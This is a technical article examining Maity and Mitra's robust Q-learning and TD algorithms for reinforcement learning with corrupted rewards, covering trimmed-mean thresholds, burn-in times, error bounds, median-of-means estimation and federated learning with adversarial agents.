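Let r̄ be the bound on genuine rewards and K the constant in the error bound of the trimmed mean. For the first 2·log(4/δ₁) iterations, the threshold is 2r̄. After that it is

G_t = K r̄ · ( √(log(4/δ₁)/t) + √ε ) + r̄.

This is the largest possible mean reward plus the largest error that the trimmed mean should make after t samples, so an accurate estimate never exceeds it. If genuine rewards have no upper limit, Maity and Mitra redefine r̄ as a bound on both the standard deviations and the absolute mean rewards. The algorithm and the proof then work without other changes.

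### One step of Robust Async-Q

The 2026 algorithm, Robust Async-Q, handles asynchronous data. Maity and Mitra first analyse it under the usual simplification that each state is an independent draw from the long-run distribution.

At step t, the learner observes the state s_t, the action a_t, the next state and a possibly false reward. It appends the reward to the history for (s_t, a_t) and computes the trimmed mean of that history, now with δ₁ = δ/(4T). δ₁ no longer includes the factor N because the learner uses only one estimate per step. If the estimate exceeds the threshold in absolute value, the learner replaces it with 0. It then updates only the table entry for (s_t, a_t).

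The threshold depends on a burn-in time,

T₀ = (104/(3λ_min)) · log(8NT/δ₁), rounded up.

Let σ be an upper bound on the standard deviation of genuine rewards, and σ̃ the larger of σ and a bound on the absolute mean rewards. Then G_t = 0 for t ≤ T₀, and for later steps

G_t = Kσ · ( √( 4·log(8/δ₁) / (3λ_min·t) ) + √ε ) + σ̃.

During burn-in, the learner treats every reward as 0, so its table stays at its initial value of zero and the learner only collects data. The synchronous algorithm, by contrast, updates its table from the first iteration.

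In a problem with 100 state-action pairs that the learner visits equally often, λ_min = 0.01. If γ = 0.9, ε = δ = 0.01, σ = σ̃ = 1 and the learner takes a million steps, the burn-in time is about 140,000 steps, or 14 per cent of the run. With K = 100, as in the paper's experiments, the threshold is about 25 just after burn-in and about 16 at the end. It can never fall below Kσ√ε + σ̃ = 11. Since no mean reward exceeds 1, the threshold removes only estimates that are badly wrong.

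Robust Async-Q keeps the clean-data rate mainly by using a trimmed mean. Suppose that a false reward of −10,000 arrives late in the run. With this example's step size of 0.0138, it would lower an entry of the vanilla Q-learning table by 138, although no entry of Q* can exceed 10 in absolute value. In Robust Async-Q, clipping reduces the false reward to an ordinary value, one of thousands in the state-action pair's history.

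The burn-in time is too short for the estimator as specified. In the example, the proof guarantees about 1,050 rewards for each pair by the end of burn-in. That satisfies the stated condition of the trimmed-mean theorem, but the clipping limits don't exist until a pair has about 8,500 rewards. A burn-in about eight times as long would fix this, and it would change only the constants in the final bound as long as ε isn't close to 1/24.

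Robust Async-Q also faces a weaker adversary than the synchronous algorithm. Under strong contamination, the adversary could concentrate all its corruption on the least visited state-action pair. With ε = λ_min = 0.01, it could falsify nearly every reward from that pair, and no estimator could recover the true mean. Huber contamination prevents this because it falsifies about the same share of rewards for every pair.

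### Why trimming is not enough

The error bound of the trimmed mean has two limitations. It requires a minimum number of samples, which a rarely visited state-action pair may not have for a long time. It can also fail, with probability up to δ₁, and the estimate may then be wrong by any amount. This can happen, for example, when most samples in the calibration half are false, so that the clipping limits are also false values.

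Although the final guarantee holds only with high probability, the proof needs reward estimates that are bounded with certainty. Maity and Mitra use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality to show that random errors average out, and it requires a limit on the size of each error that always holds. The errors depend on the table, which contains past reward estimates, so even a small chance of an unbounded estimate would rule out such a limit.

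The threshold supplies this limit because the reward that enters the update never exceeds G_t. The proof works whether the learner clips an extreme estimate, as in the 2024 paper, or sets it to 0, as in the 2026 paper. If the threshold were too low, the learner would reject accurate estimates and introduce its own bias, and if it were too high, the limit on the errors would be too weak to give the 1/√T rate.

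### The guarantee for Robust Async-Q

Theorem 2 of Maity and Mitra uses the step size

α = log T / (λ_min(1−γ)T)

and requires T to exceed both the burn-in time and log T/(λ_min(1−γ)), which keeps α below 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ ≤ d₀/T + O( σ̃ · log T · √(log(NT/δ)) / ( λ_min^(3/2) · (1−γ)^(5/2) · √T ) ) + O( σ√ε / (λ_min(1−γ)) ),

where d₀ is the error of the initial table. (The theorem as printed has σ̃ in the last term, but the proof gives the smaller σ.)

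| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| d₀/T | What remains of the initial error after T steps |
| σ̃ | Scale of the genuine rewards, which limits the size of the table |
| 1/√T | Averaging of random errors over the run |
| log T | Step size |
| √(log(NT/δ)) | Requirement that the bounds hold for all pairs and all steps at once |
| 1/λ_min^(3/2) | Rare visits, which mean few rewards and few updates for some pairs |
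| 1/(1−γ)^(5/2) | Size of the table, step size and accumulation of errors through bootstrapping |
| σ√ε | Unavoidable error of the trimmed mean |
| 1/(λ_min(1−γ)) | Accumulation of that error in the table |

As in the synchronous case, the rate in T and the power of 1/(1−γ) match the clean-data bounds that Martin Wainwright (2019) and Guannan Qu and Adam Wierman (2020) proved for vanilla Q-learning.

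The theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't predict the error in a problem of moderate size. If we set the hidden constants to 1 in the example with 100 pairs, the middle term is about 21,000 after a million steps, while a table of zeros is never off by more than 10. More data would eventually shrink this term, but the corruption term would stay at 0.1 · 100 · 10 = 100. With these constants, the corruption term drops below 10 only if √ε is smaller than λ_min, which here means fewer than one false reward in 10,000. The synchronous bound has no factor 1/λ_min, so its corruption term in the same example is 1.

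In a summary for lay readers, Maity and Mitra write that their approach finds the best path "at the same speed as if they were processing entirely flawless data". The theorem supports this for the dependence on T, but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best path. If the final table is off by at most b, the learner is certain to choose the best action only in states where it beats every alternative by more than 2b. Since b doesn't shrink to zero, the learner may never correctly rank actions whose values are close.

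### An equation for the error

The proof is easiest to follow for synchronous data. Each update involves two errors besides the current error of the table:

- The reward error e_t(s,a) is the difference between the reward that the learner uses and the true mean R(s,a).
- The transition noise w_t(s,a) is γ · max over a′ of Q_t(s′,a′) for the observed next state s′, minus the average of this quantity over all possible next states.

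Since 𝒯 leaves Q* unchanged, subtracting Q* from both sides of the update gives

Q_{t+1} − Q* = (1−α)(Q_t − Q*) + α(𝒯Q_t − 𝒯Q*) + α(e_t + w_t).

Let d_t be the largest absolute entry of Q_t − Q*. If we apply the equation repeatedly and use the γ-contraction of 𝒯, we get

d_{t+1} ≤ (1−α)^(t+1) · d₀ + γ · Σ α(1−α)^(t−k) · d_k + A_t,

where the sum runs over k = 0, …, t, and A_t is the largest absolute entry of Σ α(1−α)^(t−k) · (e_k + w_k). This last quantity is a weighted sum of all past errors, with the most recent ones counting most.

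Suppose A_t never exceeds some number W. Then, by induction,

d_t ≤ (1 − α(1−γ))^t · d₀ + W/(1−γ).

The induction works because 𝒯 shrinks a past error of W/(1−γ) to γW/(1−γ), and adding the new error W brings the total back to W/(1−γ). For synchronous data, the step size is log T/((1−γ)T), so the first term is at most d₀/T after T steps. It remains to show that W is of order 1/√T + √ε, apart from logarithms and powers of 1/(1−γ).

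In vanilla Q-learning, each update uses a fresh reward, so independent errors partly cancel. Reward errors in the robust algorithm don't average out this way, because consecutive estimates come from almost the same history, and if one is too high, the next probably is too. Maity and Mitra therefore add up the absolute values of the errors. This is good enough because each estimate is already an average, and its error after k samples is at most of order r̄(√(log(4/δ₁)/k) + √ε).

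The weights α(1−α)^(t−k) add up to at most 1, so the √ε part contributes at most K r̄√ε to W. This becomes K r̄√ε/(1−γ) in the final error, which is the additive corruption term. For the other part, the sum of 1/√k up to T is at most 2√T, and multiplying by α gives 2·log T/((1−γ)√T).

### Noise that depends on the corruption

The transition noise does average out. The next state is a genuine random draw, so w_t has mean zero whatever the table looks like at that moment. A sequence of errors that each have mean zero given the past is called a martingale difference sequence. If the k-th error never exceeds c_k in absolute value, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum by

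√( 2 · log(2/δ) · Σ c_k² )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For errors of equal size, the sum thus grows like the square root of their number and not like the number itself.

The adversary can't bias the noise w_t, but it can affect its size, because w_t is a difference between table entries and false rewards influence those entries. Maity and Mitra call this a coupling between noise and corruption. It doesn't arise in the analysis of vanilla Q-learning on clean data, and it means they must bound the table entries before they can bound the noise.

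The threshold makes this possible. In the notation of the asynchronous algorithm, G_t is at most 3Kσ̃ at every step. Suppose that no entry of the current table exceeds 3Kσ̃/(1−γ) in absolute value. An updated entry is then at most

(1−α) · 3Kσ̃/(1−γ) + α · ( 3Kσ̃ + γ · 3Kσ̃/(1−γ) ) = 3Kσ̃/(1−γ),

so the same limit holds for the next table. The initial table is zero, so the limit holds throughout the run with certainty, whatever the adversary does. It is a loose limit, 3,000 in the example with 100 pairs, where the entries of Q* are at most 10. For the 1/√T rate, it only matters that the limit doesn't grow with T.

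### Rare visits and the burn-in time

With asynchronous data, the learner updates a pair only when it visits it. Maity and Mitra compare this with an averaged process in which every pair (s,a) receives a fraction λ(s,a) of an update at each step, where λ(s,a) is the long-run share of visits to that pair. In the averaged process, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ_min(1−γ) per step. The difference between the real and the averaged process is another random error with mean zero. Its size also depends on the table, so the limit on the entries covers it too. The two kinds of noise together are at most 12Kσ̃/(1−γ) per step, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds their weighted sum by

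(12Kσ̃/(1−γ)) · √( (2α/λ_min) · log(4NT/δ) )

for all pairs and all steps at once, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The step size α is proportional to log T/T, so this is of order 1/√T up to logarithms.

The number of visits to each pair is now random, while the error bound for the trimmed mean assumes a fixed number of samples. After t steps, the expected number of visits to (s,a) is λ(s,a)·t. By Bernstein's inequality, the probability that the actual number is below three quarters of this is at most

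2 · exp( −3λ(s,a)·t/104 ).

The burn-in time T₀ is long enough that the sum of these probabilities over all pairs and all steps from T₀ on is at most δ₁/4. So, with probability at least 1 − δ₁/4, every pair has at least ¾·λ_min·t rewards in its history at every step t after burn-in.

Maity and Mitra then consider each possible number of visits separately. Once the number is fixed, the trimmed mean's error bound applies. The bound is weakest at the smallest number of visits, ¾·λ_min·t, which is why the threshold formula contains the factor 4/(3λ_min·t). The probability of at least one failure across all steps after burn-in is at most 2δ₁T = δ/2.

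If no failure occurs, every estimate after burn-in lies within

Kσ · ( √( 4·log(8/δ₁) / (3λ_min·t) ) + √ε )

of the true mean. The true mean is at most σ̃ in absolute value, so the estimate can't exceed G_t, and the learner never rejects it. This is the key lemma of the paper. The threshold guarantees bounded tables in every case, yet with probability at least 1 − δ/2 it changes nothing after burn-in, so it adds no bias of its own.

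During burn-in, the reward error is at most σ̃ per step, because the learner uses 0 in place of a mean reward of at most that size. These steps contribute at most ασ̃T₀ to W. Since T₀ is smaller than T, this is at most ασ̃√(T₀T), which is again of order 1/√T up to logarithms.

The powers of λ_min and 1−γ in Theorem 2 come from different parts of this argument. After division by 1−γ, the noise contributes 1/(λ_min(1−γ)^(5/2)), while the reward estimates contribute 1/(λ_min^(3/2)(1−γ)²). The theorem uses the larger power of λ_min and the larger power of 1−γ, which makes the bound simpler but weaker. In the example with 100 pairs, the two factors are about 32,000 and 100,000, and the combined factor is about 316,000.

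The factor 1/λ_min in the corruption term arises when Maity and Mitra add up the reward errors. They count an error of Kσ√ε for each state-action pair at every step, although the learner updates a pair only when it visits that pair. Under Huber contamination, the least visited pair has the same share of false rewards as any other, and the lemma gives all pairs the same √ε error. Yet Maity and Mitra explain the factor by saying that corrupted data for the least visited pair make its mean reward harder to estimate.

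### When the scale of the rewards is unknown

The threshold formula contains σ and σ̃, so the learner must know bounds on the means and standard deviations of genuine rewards. The trimmed mean itself doesn't need them. In a variant called Robust Async-RAQ, where RAQ refers to reward-agnostic Q-learning, Maity and Mitra replace both bounds in the threshold with t^p, where p is a positive integer:

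G̃_t = K·t^p · ( √( 4·log(8/δ₁) / (3λ_min·t) ) + √ε ) + t^p for t > T₀, and 0 before that.

The function t^p eventually exceeds the constant σ̃. If σ̃ = 1,000, this takes 1,000 steps for p = 1 but only four for p = 5. From then on, the new threshold is at least as high as the old one, and the learner accepts every accurate estimate. The crossover usually happens during burn-in, when the learner isn't using its estimates anyway.

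The threshold shrinks only in Robust Async-Q, although the lay summary describes it as a "self-shrinking" safety zone in both algorithms. In the other algorithm, the threshold G̃_t grows roughly like t^p. With p = 5, it exceeds 10²⁹ at the end of burn-in in the example with 100 pairs. A threshold this high will hardly ever reject anything in practice, so the protection against false rewards comes from the trimmed mean. The threshold's purpose is to give the proof a bound that holds with certainty.

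That limit is now much weaker, because the same induction as before guarantees only that the table's entries stay below 3KT^p/(1−γ), which grows with T. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality would then give a noise bound of order T^(p−1/2). Even for p = 1, this bound would grow like √T and be useless.

A much better limit holds with high probability. If all the trimmed means after burn-in are accurate, the entries stay below 3Kσ̃/(1−γ), just as in Robust Async-Q. The ordinary inequality can't use this because it needs limits that hold with certainty. Maity and Mitra found a suitable replacement in work by Shamir and Spencer from 1987 on the colouring of random graphs. It applies to a martingale X₀, …, X_n, which is a running total of errors that each have mean zero given the past. Suppose that the i-th step of this total is

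- at most b_i with certainty, and
- at most c_i, a smaller number, with probability at least 1 − r,

and that b_i√r ≤ c_i. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2n√r,

|X_n − X₀| ≤ √( 32 · log(2/δ) · Σ c_i² ) + √r · Σ b_i.

The main term contains only the small limits c_i. The large limits b_i appear in a correction multiplied by √r, so this correction is negligible if large steps are rare enough.

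The proof builds a second martingale that copies the first but skips any step larger than c_i. The remaining steps no longer have mean exactly zero, so the proof subtracts this bias, which is at most b_i√r per step, to restore the martingale property. If the chance of a large step, given the current value, ever reaches √r, the second martingale stops moving. Its steps are never larger than 2c_i, so the ordinary Azuma-Hoeffding inequality applies to it. With probability at least 1 − 2n√r, no large step occurs and the second martingale never stops. The two martingales then differ only by the subtracted biases, which add up to at most √r · Σ b_i.

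To make r small enough, the learner gives the trimmed mean a much smaller failure probability,

δ₁ = δ² / ( 512 · N² · T^(2p+3) ).

Here r = 2δ₁T, so √r is small enough to offset both the factor T^p in the b_i and the number of steps. The correction term is then of order α/(1−γ), which shrinks like (log T)/T, faster than the main term.

Such a small δ₁ is affordable because it appears only inside logarithms. Theorem 4 gives, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

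‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ ≤ d₀/T + O( σ̃^(1+1/(2p)) · log T · √(log(NT/δ)) / ( λ_min^(3/2) · (1−γ)^(5/2) · √T ) ) + O( σ√ε / (λ_min(1−γ)) ).

The corruption term is the same as before. The middle term has an extra factor of σ̃^(1/(2p)). For σ̃ = 1,000, this factor is about 32 when p = 1 and about 2 when p = 5. It accounts for the steps after burn-in during which t^p is still below σ̃. If t^p passes σ̃ during burn-in, there are no such steps, and the proof works without the factor.

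A larger p also loosens the bound through a factor of order √p, which the O-notation omits. Maity and Mitra recommend values between 5 and 10. The effect of p is easier to see in the burn-in time, which depends on log(1/δ₁). In the example with 100 pairs, burn-in takes about 140,000 steps if the learner knows the reward statistics. If it doesn't, burn-in takes about 396,000 steps for p = 1 and 779,000 for p = 5. With p = 5, the learner spends more than three quarters of a million-step run collecting data before its first real update. In the theorem, this counts as a constant factor because the burn-in time grows only logarithmically with T.

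### Data from a single trajectory

The argument so far assumes that each state is drawn independently. On a real trajectory, the transition noise still has mean zero given the past, but the difference between the real and averaged processes does not, because the current state partly determines which state-action pairs the learner visits next. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the visit counts also requires independence.

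To deal with this, Maity and Mitra keep only every τ-th sample. They define the mixing time as the number of steps the chain needs, from any starting point, to come within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation distance. Each further mixing time at least halves the remaining distance. They set τ to the mixing time multiplied by log₂(2T/δ), rounded up, so that at most δ/(2T) of the distance remains by the next kept sample.

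The kept samples are then almost independent. To make this precise, Maity and Mitra use a coupling, which generates two random sequences together so that they agree as often as possible. They couple the kept samples with a sequence of independent draws from the long-run distribution. The probability that the two sequences differ anywhere is at most the number of kept samples times the remaining distance, and therefore at most δ/2. If the sequences and their rewards are identical, the algorithm returns the same table for both. The guarantee for independent data therefore also holds for the trajectory, with an additional failure probability of δ/2.

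The learner now has T/τ useful samples instead of T, so Theorem 6 has the same form as Theorem 4, except that the middle term is larger by a factor of √τ. The corruption term doesn't change because it doesn't depend on the number of samples, and keeping only samples taken at fixed intervals leaves the share of false rewards at about ε. For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that the trajectory starts in its long-run distribution.

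The loss of data can be large. For T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is 28. If the mixing time is 10 steps, the learner keeps one sample in 280, or about 3,600 in total. The burn-in time is also 280 times as long, so the theorem wouldn't apply to a run of this length. Slow mixing also worsens the error bounds for vanilla Q-learning on clean data, but vanilla Q-learning uses every sample.

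Some of this loss seems avoidable. Maity and Mitra assume that the reward noise is independent over time and of everything else, so the genuine rewards from one state-action pair are independent draws from the same distribution, even if the visits to that pair are correlated. The learner could presumably use every reward from that pair for the trimmed mean and skip samples only when it updates the table.

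Keeping samples only at fixed intervals also relies on Huber contamination, because a strong adversary who knew the spacing could attack only the samples that the learner keeps. With a spacing of 280, the learner keeps 0.36 per cent of the data, so an adversary with ε = 0.01 could falsify almost all of the kept samples.

### Memory, false next states and large state spaces

Vanilla Q-learning stores only its table, which has 100 numbers in the example. Robust Async-Q also stores every reward it receives, and at each step it sorts half of the current pair's history. After a million steps, it stores a million rewards and sorts about 5,000 values per step. Maity and Mitra suggest reducing the memory with online robust estimators, which process samples as they arrive.

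The algorithm filters rewards but not next states. False next states can do only limited damage in a finite problem, because the adversary has to pick an existing state, while a false reward can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an adversary replaces the next state with probability ε, and no mean reward exceeds R̄ in absolute value. The optimal values of two states differ by at most 2R̄/(1−γ), so the solution of the Bellman equation moves by at most 2γεR̄/(1−γ)². For R̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.8, or 18% of the maximum value of 10. Maity and Mitra list corrupted transitions as future work, and their paper on batching covers that case.

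Large state spaces are a more basic obstacle, because the method needs thousands of rewards from each state-action pair, and in a problem with millions of states most pairs never occur that often. A learner that describes states by features has to combine rewards from states with different mean rewards, so it can't take a trimmed mean for each pair.

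## Does the result carry over to evaluating a fixed policy with function approximation?

Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, handles large state spaces in policy evaluation, the task of estimating V for a fixed policy. It keeps one robust average per feature instead of one per state. Its error shrinks at the clean-data rate until it reaches a level proportional to ε. But the factor multiplying ε can be large, and part of it seems to come from the algorithm rather than the problem.

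### The projected Bellman equation

As before, the learner approximates V(s) by ⟨φ(s), θ⟩. The feature vector φ(s) has K entries, far fewer than there are states. Maity and Mitra assume that every feature vector has length at most 1 and that no feature is a linear combination of the others.

For a fixed policy μ, the Bellman operator contains no maximum:

(𝒯_μ V)(s) = R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)].

The true value function is its only fixed point. But if we apply 𝒯_μ to values of the form ⟨φ(s), θ⟩, the result is usually a list of values that no weight vector can reproduce. The limit of vanilla TD on clean data, θ*, therefore solves the projected Bellman equation

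Φθ* = Π 𝒯_μ(Φθ*).

Here Φθ is the list of approximate values for all states. The projection Π replaces any list of values with the closest one that the features can represent, where closeness gives more weight to frequently visited states.

Suppose a process has two states, each equally likely at every step, with rewards 2 and 0 and γ = 0.5. The true values are 3 and 1. If the only feature equals 1 in both states, the learner has to assign them the same value. Then θ* = 2, because applying 𝒯_μ to the values (2, 2) gives (3, 1), and the projection averages these back to (2, 2). Robust-TD estimates this θ*, so its guarantee doesn't cover the error of 1 that the single feature causes in each state.

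### The rewards enter through one vector

We can write the TD update as

θ_new = θ_old + α · (A_t θ_old + b_t),

where A_t = γφ(s)φ(s′)ᵀ − φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ and b_t = r · φ(s). The matrix A_t depends only on the states, which are genuine in this model. The reward appears only in b_t, whose long-run average is

b = Σ π(s) · R(s) · φ(s),

where the sum runs over all states and π(s) is the long-run share of time in state s. A learner that can estimate the K entries of b robustly can use A_t as it is.

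The algorithm could estimate R(s) and π(s) separately for every state, but that requires storing as many numbers as there are states, which the features are meant to avoid. A robust average of the raw rewards avoids this storage but estimates the wrong quantity, Σ π(s)R(s). Maity and Mitra instead multiply each observed reward by the i-th feature of the current state and take a robust average of these products. If the trajectory starts in its long-run distribution, each product with an uncorrupted reward has mean b_i.

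In the two-state example the rewards contain no noise, so a separate median for each state would recover them exactly, but the pooled products are a random mixture of 2s and 0s, in which a false 2 looks like a visit to the first state. The error bound therefore depends on σ₁, the largest of 1, the noise level ρ and the largest absolute mean reward r̄, and its corruption term stays positive even when ρ = 0.

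### Averages in buckets

Consecutive products are correlated because they come from one trajectory. Maity and Mitra's estimator for such data, RUMEM, takes N products and a failure probability δ and works as follows:

1. Keep only every τ-th product, where τ is the mixing time multiplied by log₂(6N/δ). This leaves n products that are almost independent.
2. Divide them into L buckets of equal size.
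3. Average each bucket.
4. Return the median of the L averages.

With one bucket, this is the ordinary average, and with n buckets it is the median. The following example has 15 samples, two of them false, and a true mean of 5.

| Bucket | Samples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7, 3, **590** | 200 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 5 | 6 |
| 5 | **300**, 2, 4 | 102 |

The median of the five averages is 6, while the ordinary average of all the samples is 63.4. If we divide the same samples, in the same order, into three buckets of five, the averages are 5, 121.6 and 63.6, and the median is 63.6. Two false samples can corrupt two buckets, which is enough to corrupt the median when there are three buckets but not when there are five.

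A clean majority keeps the median within the range of the clean averages, but the estimate can still be inaccurate because some clean averages may be too high by chance. RUMEM therefore uses at least eight times as many buckets as there are likely to be false samples, so that at most an eighth of the buckets are spoiled. For the median to be too high, half of all the averages must be too high, so clean buckets with high averages must make up at least three eighths of the total. By Chebyshev's inequality, each clean average exceeds the chosen error level with probability at most a quarter. The probability that that many clean averages do so falls exponentially with L.

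More buckets also mean smaller ones. Since L is at least 12εn, a bucket contains at most 1/(12ε) samples, or eight for ε = 0.01, however long the trajectory is. The typical error of a bucket's average is therefore of order σ₁√ε. Maity and Mitra prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − b_i| ≤ Cσ₁ · ( √ε + √(τ · log(N/δ)/N) ),

where C is a constant. This is the bound for the trimmed mean with N/τ samples in place of N, apart from a slightly larger logarithm.

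The two estimators differ when the data have light tails. Suppose the genuine products are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the adversary inserts huge positive values under Huber contamination. For ε = 0.01, about 8% of the buckets are spoiled, which moves the median by about 0.037σ. For ε = 0.0001, the buckets are a hundred times larger, so the spoiled share is still 8%, but the median moves by only 0.0038σ. The error falls like √ε, and a trimmed mean would do much better on such data. The argument that the kept samples are almost independent would also work for a trimmed mean, so Robust-TD could presumably use one.

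### Robust-TD and its guarantee

Robust-TD leaves θ at its initial value during a burn-in period. At each later step, it does the following:

1. It applies RUMEM to all past products for each of the K features, with δ = 1/(KT²), and combines the results into a vector b̂_t.
2. If b̂_t is longer than a threshold G_t + σ₁, it replaces b̂_t with zero.
3. It sets θ_new = θ_old + α(A_t θ_old + b̂_t).

The threshold serves the same purpose as in robust Q-learning. G_t is the largest error that b̂_t should have, and the true b has length at most σ₁. Unlike the single-trajectory version of robust Q-learning, Robust-TD uses every transition for its updates and skips samples only when it estimates b.

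Let ω be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ π(s)φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. It is small when the trajectory carries little information about some combination of the features. Theorem 3 of Maity and Mitra gives

E‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ Õ( τσ²K / (ω²(1−γ)²T) ) + O( εσ₁²K / (ω²(1−γ)²) ),

where τ now stands for the mixing time and σ is the largest of σ₁, ‖θ*‖ and the length of the initial weight vector. The error is squared, so the two terms correspond to the usual 1/√T and √ε.

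Both terms follow from a bound on how the expected squared error d_t changes in one step. With β = ω(1−γ) and constant factors omitted, it is

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αβ/2) · d_t + α²τKσ² + (α/β) · Kσ₁² · ( ε + τ·log²(KT)/t ).

The factor 1 − αβ/2 arises because the average update pulls θ towards θ* with a strength of at least β. The second term comes from the random transitions and the third from the error in b̂_t. If a quantity shrinks by a fraction αβ/2 at each step and gains a fixed amount p, it settles at 2p/(αβ). The contribution from ε therefore settles at a multiple of εKσ₁²/β², which doesn't depend on the step size. The contribution from the transition noise settles at a multiple of ατKσ²/β, and substituting the step size α = 4·log T/(βT) gives the first term of the theorem.

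As in Q-learning, false rewards affect the size of the transition noise, here through θ_t. θ_t and A_t are also correlated along a trajectory, so Maity and Mitra compare θ_t with the weights one mixing time earlier, which are almost independent of A_t. The threshold limits how far the weights can move during that time.

Theorem 3 doesn't state an upper limit on ε, but its proof assumes that ε is at most 1/192, or about 0.5%. RUMEM's bound also applies only to long trajectories. With ten features, a mixing time of ten steps and ε = 0.005, the trajectory must have at least about 30 million steps.

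Maity and Mitra report that, on clean data, the first term matches up to logarithms the bounds that Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) and Srikant and Ying (2019) proved for vanilla TD. Its dependence on τ, ω, γ and T is the same as in the 2018 bound, though the comparison leaves out K. Both earlier papers assume that the reward is a fixed function of the state, whereas Robust-TD allows noisy rewards with finite variance.

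### How much of the corruption term is necessary?

For the lower bound, Maity and Mitra apply the two-world argument to a process with one state. Any estimator has an error of at least order ρ√ε/(1−γ) with probability one half in at least one of the two worlds. The squared error is then at least of order ρ²ε/(1−γ)², which matches Theorem 3 in ε and 1−γ, and also in ρ if the noise is at least as large as 1 and r̄. Because the process has only one state, the argument can't settle whether the bound must depend on K and ω, and Maity and Mitra acknowledge that they have no lower bound to support the factor 1/ω².

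The length of θ* is at most σ₁/(ω(1−γ)), so the corruption term is, up to a constant, εK times the largest possible ‖θ*‖². With K = 200 features and ε = 0.005, εK is 1, so the bound allows an error as large as θ*.

The factor K seems avoidable. The proof bounds the variance of each feature's products by 2σ₁². But since a feature vector has length at most 1, the K variances sum to at most 2σ₁². If we apply RUMEM's bound to each feature with its own variance and add the squared errors, K drops out of the corruption term.

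Maity and Mitra explain the role of ω with the case where every state has its own feature. Then ω is the share of visits to the rarest state, and they argue that scarce data should favour the adversary. But the main difficulty for Robust-TD is that most buckets can contain no visit to a given state, however many visits there are in total. Suppose there are 100 equally frequent states, the reward is always 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.005. Each bucket contains at most 16 products, so for any given state about 85% of the buckets contain no visit and average exactly zero. The median is therefore zero for every state, and Robust-TD converges to a value of 0 everywhere instead of 10, even without an attack.

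A larger sample wouldn't help, because the size of the buckets depends on ε, not T. The same problem affects any feature that is nonzero less than about 8ε of the time. A separate robust average for each state, as in robust Q-learning, would keep the error in each value at order ρ√ε/(1−γ) once every state had enough visits. In this special case, 1/ω² therefore comes from how Robust-TD pools the data. Whether the same is true for general features is an open question.

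TD belongs to stochastic approximation, a family of methods that solve equations from noisy observations. Other work in this family assumes a different adversary. *Gradient-Free Approaches is a Key to an Efficient Interaction with Markovian Stochasticity* (2026) studies an algorithm that optimises a function using only its noisy values. The adversary may add an error to every value, and the convergence guarantee still holds if these errors stay below a threshold. Robust-TD addresses the opposite case, in which only a few values are false but they can be arbitrarily large.

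### Many agents, some of them adversarial

If m agents explore copies of the same environment and pool what they learn, the clean-data rate improves from 1/√T to 1/√(mT), where T is the number of samples per agent. In federated Q-learning, the agents send summaries to a central server and keep their raw data private. An adversary who controls some agents can send false summaries.

*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies this problem for synchronous data, and *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends it to agents that each follow a trajectory. In both papers, ε is the fraction of adversarial agents, who know everything and can send any message.

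The algorithms divide the run into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the server sends its current table Q to all agents. Each honest agent keeps Q fixed during the epoch and, for each state-action pair (s,a), averages r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) over its visits to that pair. This average estimates (𝒯Q)(s,a). The server combines the agents' estimates with a robust mean and updates the table once. Because the average of H samples varies only by about 1/√H, honest agents send similar messages, and an adversary can't move the robust mean far. The number of epochs grows only like log(mT)/(1−γ), so each epoch contains a large part of the data.

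With median of means at the server, the error for synchronous data is, up to logarithms and powers of 1/(1−γ),

1/√(mT) + √ε/√T.

For trajectories, the server uses a trimmed mean, and the error is

1/√(λ_min·mT) + ε/√(λ_min·T).

The speed-up from m agents applies to the first term but not the second. With 10,000 agents and clean data, pooling makes the error 100 times smaller than that of one agent. If 1% of the agents are adversarial (ε = 0.01), the error is about 50 times smaller with the trimmed mean and 9 times smaller with median of means, ignoring constants and logarithms. However many agents join, the gain can't exceed 1/ε = 100 with the trimmed mean or 1/√ε = 10 with median of means. The trimmed mean does better because each message is an average of many bounded quantities and so has light tails.

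Unlike the penalty in Robust-TD, the corruption term here vanishes as T grows. The adversary controls whole agents and the honest agents have clean data, so each honest agent could learn Q* on its own at the rate 1/√T. If false rewards made up a fraction ε of every agent's data, all the averages could have the same bias, and a robust mean at the server would not remove it.

For the trajectory setting, Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order ε/((1−γ)√T) is unavoidable, even if the server sees all the raw rewards. Their upper bound matches this in ε and T, up to logarithms, but has 1/(1−γ)^(5/2) instead of 1/(1−γ). They conjecture, but do not prove, that the corruption term must depend on λ_min. These bounds assume that each agent's states are independent draws. For a real trajectory, the agents keep only well-separated samples, which increases both error terms by a factor of √τ,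 where τ is the spacing.

The method also works when each agent can reach only part of the environment. The smallest number of agents that visit any one state-action pair then replaces m, and the adversary may control at most a fraction ε of the agents that visit each pair. Without this limit, all the agents that visit some pair could be adversarial, and the server would have no genuine data about it.

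Maity and Mitra note that earlier papers on robust multi-agent TD and Q-learning give only asymptotic guarantees. These guarantees establish where the estimates end up with unlimited data but not how fast they get there, so they can't show whether adding agents speeds up learning.

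## Can the additive term be avoided, and how tight are the bounds?

A learner that knows only that genuine rewards have finite variance cannot avoid the additive term. In their 2026 paper on asynchronous data, Maity and Mitra prove that every method for estimating Q* has an error of order σ√ε/(1−γ) in some problem, however much data it collects. The corruption term of Robust Async-Q exceeds this lower bound by a factor of 1/λ_min. Their later algorithm, which works on batches of data, removes this factor, so the upper and lower bounds on the error from corrupted rewards now differ only by a constant. But the constant is large, and the terms that shrink with more data are still larger than in the best results for clean data.

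### Two decision processes that produce the same data

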